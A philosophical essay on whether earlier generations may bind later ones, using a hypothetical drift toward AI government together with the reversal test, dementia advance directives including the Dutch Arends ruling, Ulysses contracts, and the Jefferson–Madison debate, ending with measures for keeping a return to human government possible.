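A subjectivist, who thinks that value depends on people's attitudes, can reply that if no one in year thirty misses self-government, no one is worse off without it, so critics are inventing a loss. Sagoff describes a similar utilitarian reply to Tribe. The utilitarian denies that there are any obligations beyond what people want, so in his view there are none to distort. If enough people wanted real trees, he would favour planting them. Those who want everyone to have real trees, whatever people prefer, may have only a strong feeling and no theory to support it.

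This reply avoids the danger of letting an official overrule everyone's satisfaction in the name of a higher good. An official with that power can justify almost anything, and Mond does something similar when he decides which pleasures and truths other people may have. The reply also raises the fair question of who is worse off, or has a complaint, in a world where no one is unhappy and no one would change anything.

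People may not mind a loss because they do not know about it. Suppose ten billion people rate their lives 6 out of 10, but would rate them 9, by the values they already have, under an arrangement they have never considered. They do not miss the extra 3 points, but a subjectivist should agree that they could be better off. Some of Ord's desired dystopias might be bad for this reason, even if nothing has value independently of what people want.

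The dispute is therefore about a narrower case, in which people know the alternatives, are as satisfied as they could be, and still live in a way that horrifies people today. A subjectivist who thinks that only the attitudes of the people living in a world count must approve of this future. If he thinks instead that each person judges by her own values, a citizen of year one may condemn the future by hers without claiming that they are objectively correct, and a citizen of year thirty may praise it by his. But then neither citizen's verdict has more authority than the other's, and the later citizen can suspect that the earlier one just prefers what she is used to.

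### Bias towards one's own time

The suspicion is reasonable, because people have often thought that the next generation's music, manners or religion showed that something terrible had happened to it. Tribe saw the danger in his own position, and warned that treating the existing natural order as sacred could freeze society as it is and leave those without privileges permanently deprived. He thought it just as mistaken to reject plastic trees merely because they were unnatural as to accept them merely because people had come to like them.

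Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to look for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask her whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is at or near the best one, and she should explain why. She may have a good explanation, such as the disruption of changing or the risk of an unknown side effect. If she has none, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one.

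We can apply the test to Barry by asking about people's attachment to nature. He thought a large fall in it would be horrible. If he also thought it would be bad for people to love nature more than they do now, he would need to explain why the present level was so close to ideal. But many people who share his reaction would welcome a rise. They think people in modern cities already care too little about living things, so they do not favour the present over every alternative.

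A citizen of year one might find the test harder. She thinks it would be bad if people cared less about self-government, so she also has to say whether it would be bad if they cared so much that everyone spent four evenings a week in public meetings. If she says yes, she can explain that people also need time for friends and families. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that the best level of concern is somewhere in the middle. She would still have to explain why it is closer to the level of year one than to that of year thirty.

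Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant for cases where people oppose a change because of its burdens and risks. In an example adapted from theirs, people's concern for self-government stands at 50 on some scale, and a citizen says that both 40 and 60 would be worse. A chemical in the water is about to lower everyone to 40. The country can prevent this with a school programme that permanently adds 10 points, and she supports it. Years later, the chemical disappears, and concern will rise to 60 unless the country deliberately lowers it. If she would let it rise, she probably never thought that 60 was worse in itself. If she would support the effort to lower it to 50, she must have some reason to prefer that level other than a dislike of change.

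The same test applies to the citizens of year thirty. Suppose people still make a tenth of public decisions, and a contented citizen opposes both restoring human government and handing over the last tenth. He should explain why people should keep exactly a tenth. He may be as attached to the arrangement he grew up with as the citizens of year one were to theirs.

The reversal test is harder to apply to basic values as a whole, because someone who judges by her present values will usually think any replacement would be worse. Failing the test in this way may simply result from having values and using them to judge. A better check is whether she can name any change in her values that she would welcome, as Pettigrew's Giang does when he wishes he cared a little more for fun. If she can, she is at least not treating her own outlook as the best possible one, though she could still be wrong about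 self-government for other reasons.

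## Preserving the power to reverse a change that later people may not want reversed

The citizens of year one may be unable to prove that their values are better than those of year thirty, but they could still ask what they may do to protect their values before most people abandon them. Doctors and judges already face a version of this question. In an advance directive, a competent person gives instructions for her medical care in case she loses the ability to decide. She may write that she does not want to live with severe dementia, then develop it and be content. Her doctors have to decide whether her instructions still apply.

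### Margo

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student remembered as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Suppose Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment that would prolong her life with dementia, and then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably save her from. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin thought it would be crueller to ignore her directive than to follow it.

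Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which are in whatever a person thinks makes her life good, such as her independence or her children's success. An experiential interest ends when the person can no longer enjoy the thing, so giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted when she was five does her no good. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, it makes sense to preserve a wooden boat for the sake of the sailor who cared about it, even after he dies. Dworkin thought Margo's wish to avoid life with dementia was a critical interest. In his view, it was still hers because she had not withdrawn it while she was able to, and it outweighed her present enjoyment.

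Rebecca Dresser set out two objections to this kind of view in 1986. The first is that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so although it may be sad that her past wishes went unfulfilled, nobody can remedy that. The second is that dementia may change a patient so much that she is no longer the person who signed the directive. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that she is still the same human being even if her psychology has changed completely, and that this human being is the one she was worried about when she signed.

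Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin had underestimated many Alzheimer's patients. Dworkin defined autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character or conviction. Jaworska separates the ability to value something from the ability to work out how to act on it. A woman in the middle stages of the disease may have forgotten that she once prized independence but still care deeply about her family. If she is too confused to arrange a visit, other people can arrange it for her. On Jaworska's view, the woman's present values should guide her care as long as she has any. This does not settle how to care for a patient who enjoys music and gardening but no longer values anything in this stronger sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska has also argued that such a patient's interest in survival can outweigh her earlier interest in how her life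 story ends, since a period of senility can do only limited damage to a life that went well.

### The Dutch ruling

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Mrs Cornel, whose mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, had asked in writing for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. In the nursing home she was mostly anxious, angry or in despair, and told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. Arends eventually put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, then gave her the lethal drugs.

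A district court acquitted Arends in 2019, and in April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) found that it had not erred. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express her will, under several conditions:

- the request must specifically cover that situation, though doctors may interpret its wording in the light of other evidence of what she intended;
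- her present behaviour or words must not show that her condition differs from the one she described;
- she must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

The court also saw reason for the doctor to consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one.

Unlike Margo, Mrs Cornel was suffering, and her suffering supported the same decision as her earlier request. The court did not have to choose between them, though commentators sometimes treat the ruling as a victory for earlier wishes. A contented patient would not meet the third condition, so a Dutch doctor could not end her life however clearly she had asked for it. Wijsbek and Nys also think that nobody has a right to have a doctor kill her, but that treating someone against her earlier refusal violates her autonomy.

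### Whether citizens are like patients

The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, explains why a patient's earlier values might keep their authority. When Saul became the apostle Paul, he rejected his old values, so they no longer determined what was good for him. A woman with dementia has lost sight of her old values without rejecting them, and she can't reconsider them.

The citizens of year thirty can reconsider their preferences, because they can read, argue and vote. If they decide that self-government was never worth the trouble, they are in Saul's position. The main argument for following Margo's directive therefore doesn't justify giving the citizens of year one any authority over them. It would justify some if thirty years of AI government had left people unable to judge how the country was run.

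Wijsbek and Nys, however, say that what matters in Paul's case is that he actively revoked his old values rather than merely acquiring new ones. In the invented country, values drifted, and many citizens may have acquired new ones without ever considering the old. This does not mean that the old values still bind them, but the citizens of year one could reasonably ask that later people at least consider self-government before giving it up.

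### Ulysses and his crew

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. In a Ulysses contract, someone likewise asks others to hold her to her present decision even if she later objects. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to discuss with his students how the crew knows which Ulysses to trust.

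Part of the answer is that the enchantment ends. Elster (2000), in a book also called *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza's remark that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards for obeying his original order. If a change of values is permanent, those thanks never come. If the song had changed Ulysses for life, his crew would have had to keep him tied up until he died, and they could not have told from his protests whether he was enchanted or had learned something.

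In 1979 Jon Elster suggested that constitutions and regular elections might be ways for an electorate to bind itself against its own impulses. He later called this a mistake. In *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he explains that the historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Even Ulysses, who bound himself, also constrained others by stopping up his rowers' ears.

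Elster's essay *Ulises revisitado* gives examples of constitutional rules that bind people other than those who made them. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king, who had no part in making the rule, from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them. Similarly, if 51% of a constitutional assembly favoured strong property rights but expected to lose their majority, they could use it to require a 67% vote for any later change. If the citizens of year one required a two-thirds majority to give up human government, they too would bind others, namely the 20% who already disagreed and everyone born later.

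Elster also doubts that a society can bind itself tightly. A man who inherits a fortune can buy a certificate that he can't cash for a year, and the bank will hold him to it. Apart from international institutions, a society has no one outside it to hold it to its decisions. AI systems might do so if the citizens of year one instructed them never to dismantle certain safeguards, whatever later voters wanted. But later citizens would then be unable to decide how their country was governed, which is the loss that the citizens of year one were trying to prevent.

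In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) defends the idea of constitutional commitment against Elster. She argues that he was wrong to assume people can be committed only by their own choice. If she is right, a constitution can commit people who never voted for it. That would not settle which commitments one generation may fairly impose on the next.

### Jefferson's objection

Thomas Jefferson thought one generation could not bind later ones. In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he claimed that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but may not use up what belongs to their successors. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law expires after that time,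 because most of the adults who made it have died.

By the same reasoning, laws in the invented country would expire after about thirty years, when about half of the voters are new. Any safeguard that the citizens of year one wrote into law would expire at about the time it was needed. The laws that transferred decisions to the AI systems would also expire, so Jefferson's principle doesn't favour the existing arrangement. His comparison with usufruct gives each generation a reason to pass on the power to choose intact.

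In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argued that the living have an obligation to the dead for the improvements they inherit, and that they meet it by carrying out the wishes of those who made them. He also thought some debts were fair to pass on, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, because they benefit people not yet born. If the citizens of year one paid for the AI systems and the hospitals, they might similarly ask their successors to spend a little on keeping human government possible. Madison added that the burden on later generations must not exceed the benefit to them.

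### Five ways to keep a return possible

The citizens of year one could take several measures that keep a return possible without forcing anyone to make it. None of these measures removes outright impossibility, which is one of the five obstacles to going back, so a country that wants to protect something irreplaceable has to avoid destroying it.

| Measure | Obstacle it reduces | Once nobody wants to go back |
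|---|---|---|
| Written criteria of failure | Unwillingness due to not noticing a loss | People can ignore the result |
| Scheduled re-decisions | Unwillingness due to habit, and the effort of calling a vote | Votes continue but confirm the change |
| Skills and institutions kept working | Cost and lost know-how | They last only while someone pays |
| Communities that change later or not at all | Lost know-how, and perhaps inability to want the old arrangement | They last while their own members want them |
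| Limits on speed | None directly, but they give people time to notice the others | They can slow a return as well |

**Criteria of failure.** Mrs Cornel's directive shows how easily a criterion of failure can go wrong. In 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right." According to Wijsbek and Nys, her geriatrician had told her that the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm their request. But a directive is supposed to replace a judgement the patient can no longer make. The citizens of year one would make a similar mistake if they wrote that the country should reconsider AI government when people become dissatisfied with it.

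A better criterion would measure something other than approval. For example, the country could hold an inquiry if fewer than 40% of adults can explain how to challenge an official decision, or if auditors can't reconstruct the reasons for 95% of a sample of decisions. The criteria would have to be interpreted as circumstances changed, as the Dutch court allows doctors to do. The country could appoint two independent panels, perhaps one from abroad, to prevent officials from interpreting the criteria in a way that hid a failure. An inquiry would help people like the later residents near Clark's forest, who might still mind a loss if they noticed it. But if the figure fell to 12% and people had stopped caring whether anyone could challenge a decision, they would not care about the inquiry's findings either.

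**Scheduled re-decisions.** Jefferson argued that a law that expires is easier to manage than one that must be repealed, because the people can't assemble themselves and factions and bribery obstruct repeal. In the invented country, an expiry date would end AI government unless voters renewed it, whereas under the referendum clause it continues unless voters act. Madison feared that fixed expiry dates would encourage factions and could leave a country with no government at all. If voters didn't renew the AI systems, a transition of several years would need to follow, so that the hospitals didn't lose their administration overnight.

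Some constitutions have included similar provisions. Elster mentions that Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for an elected council to review it every seven years, and that Poland's constitution of 1791 provided for a special assembly every twenty-five years, but the Polish constitution lasted only two years. His examples suggest that a long interval is risky, because the arrangement that guarantees the review may not survive until the review is due.

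Another reason to hold votes early is that support for going back may fall over time. The option-value calculation for the invented country required a chance of more than one quarter that people would go back if things went badly. If the country holds three votes in thirty years, each with the same independent chance of a return, a little over 9% per vote is enough, ignoring the harm done in the meantime. But if support is falling, the chances might be 8%, 3% and 0.5%, for a combined chance of only about 11%. Once nobody wants to go back, a vote is unlikely to lead to a return, though it lets people reject the old arrangement deliberately instead of drifting away from it.

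If restoring human government would require 2,000 trained officials with 35-year careers, the country would have to train about 57 new ones a year. They would also need real decisions to make, since people who only rehearse may lose their skill or never acquire it. So the country could leave a few towns or one ministry under human control. This would make it easier to restore human government, and working in self-government might also give some people a reason to value it.

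The weakness is the budget, because a majority that sees no use for the officials will want to spend the money elsewhere. An endowment set up in year one could pay the officials for a while without annual votes, but later citizens could seize it. If they could not seize it, they would be paying for something they rejected, and Madison's comparison of burdens and benefits would matter.

**Communities that hold out.** A region that keeps human government would preserve its officials and habits, along with people who still hold the old values. Its residents could tell everyone else from experience what self-government is like, and visitors might find that they could want it too. Of the five measures, only this one can keep the old values alive when almost everyone else has lost them, because it relies on the wishes of a minority rather than the whole electorate.

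The minority must be free to leave, however, and its children must be able to learn about the alternative. If a region of 100,000 people lost 2% of its population each year, about 55,000 would remain after thirty years, which might be too few to show how a large country could govern itself. A region that adopts AI government ten years after the others can at least see how they have fared. But the enthusiasm of people who have already changed is weak evidence, as it was in the vampire example.

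Many countries slow constitutional change. Elster notes that in Norway one parliament must propose an amendment and another must adopt it, and that in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it. Rules like these give people time to notice what they are losing. They can also make a change harder to undo, since a vote to restore human government might face the same delay.

Slow change has another drawback when generations replace one another. If the country has ten kinds of decision to transfer and may transfer only one every four years, the process takes about forty years, and by the end most voters have no adult memory of life before it. A faster change would leave more people able to compare the two arrangements. The invented country took thirty years and drifted anyway, so limiting the speed of change would probably not have helped it much on its own.

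### The thirty-year case

Suppose the citizens of year one adopt all five measures and allow later voters to abolish them only by two votes held ten years apart. The share of voters who want the power to reverse decisions is 60% in year ten, 25% in year twenty and 5% in year thirty. In year ten, a majority renews the measures. In year twenty, a majority votes to abolish them, but they stay in force until the second vote. In year thirty, a majority votes to abolish them again, and the officials' training ends.

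The measures have given people two more chances to reconsider and kept a return practical for thirty years, but they have not made a return likely. A complete ban on abolition would have lasted longer, but only by imposing what people wanted in year one on people who had twice voted against it. Any safeguard that still works when nobody wants it must bind people against their wishes. The holdout region is a partial exception, because its own residents might keep it going without anyone being forced to live there.

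Gilbert and Ebert's experiments suggest that AI government would be less popular while people could still reverse it. If so, its supporters might also complain that scheduling a vote on it lowers the approval the vote is meant to measure.

### Preserving one generation's values

Critics can object that these measures favour one generation's values even if later people can abolish them. The citizens of year one would decide which past to preserve. They would train officials for elected ministries, though they never kept royal courts running for their own ancestors' sake. They would also decide what counts as failure, and later people would have to defend themselves against an objection that nobody alive had raised. If the change was legitimate, the measures could slow or discourage it for no good reason.

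The case of slavery makes the objection more serious. A slaveholding society that foresaw abolition could have asked for a vote every ten years on restoring slavery, money to keep the old laws and markets ready, and provinces where slavery continued. It could have described this as keeping its options open. Keeping slavery in those provinces would have wronged the people enslaved there, and even the scheduled votes would have left freed people under threat of being enslaved again. Preserving an option can harm people, so whether it is acceptable depends partly on what the option is.

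Defenders of the measures can reply that training some officials and holding a vote each decade wrongs nobody in this way. They can add that having no safeguards also favours one group, the people who designed the AI systems. If the ministries close and the officials retire, the designers' decisions in year one will have shaped the choices of year thirty more than any referendum clause would. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft a French constitution in 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent. His advice applies equally to AI government and the ministries it replaced.

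A fair version of the measures would therefore protect the power to change course in either direction. If human government were restored, citizens who later preferred AI systems could return to them. The safeguards would lapse after about thirty years unless voters renewed them, which respects Jefferson's point that the living should decide. By then the original citizens would have had a generation to persuade their successors. A citizen who still thought self-government was worth keeping could keep arguing for it or move to a region that had kept it, but she could not claim that her successors owed her another thirty years of officials they did not want.
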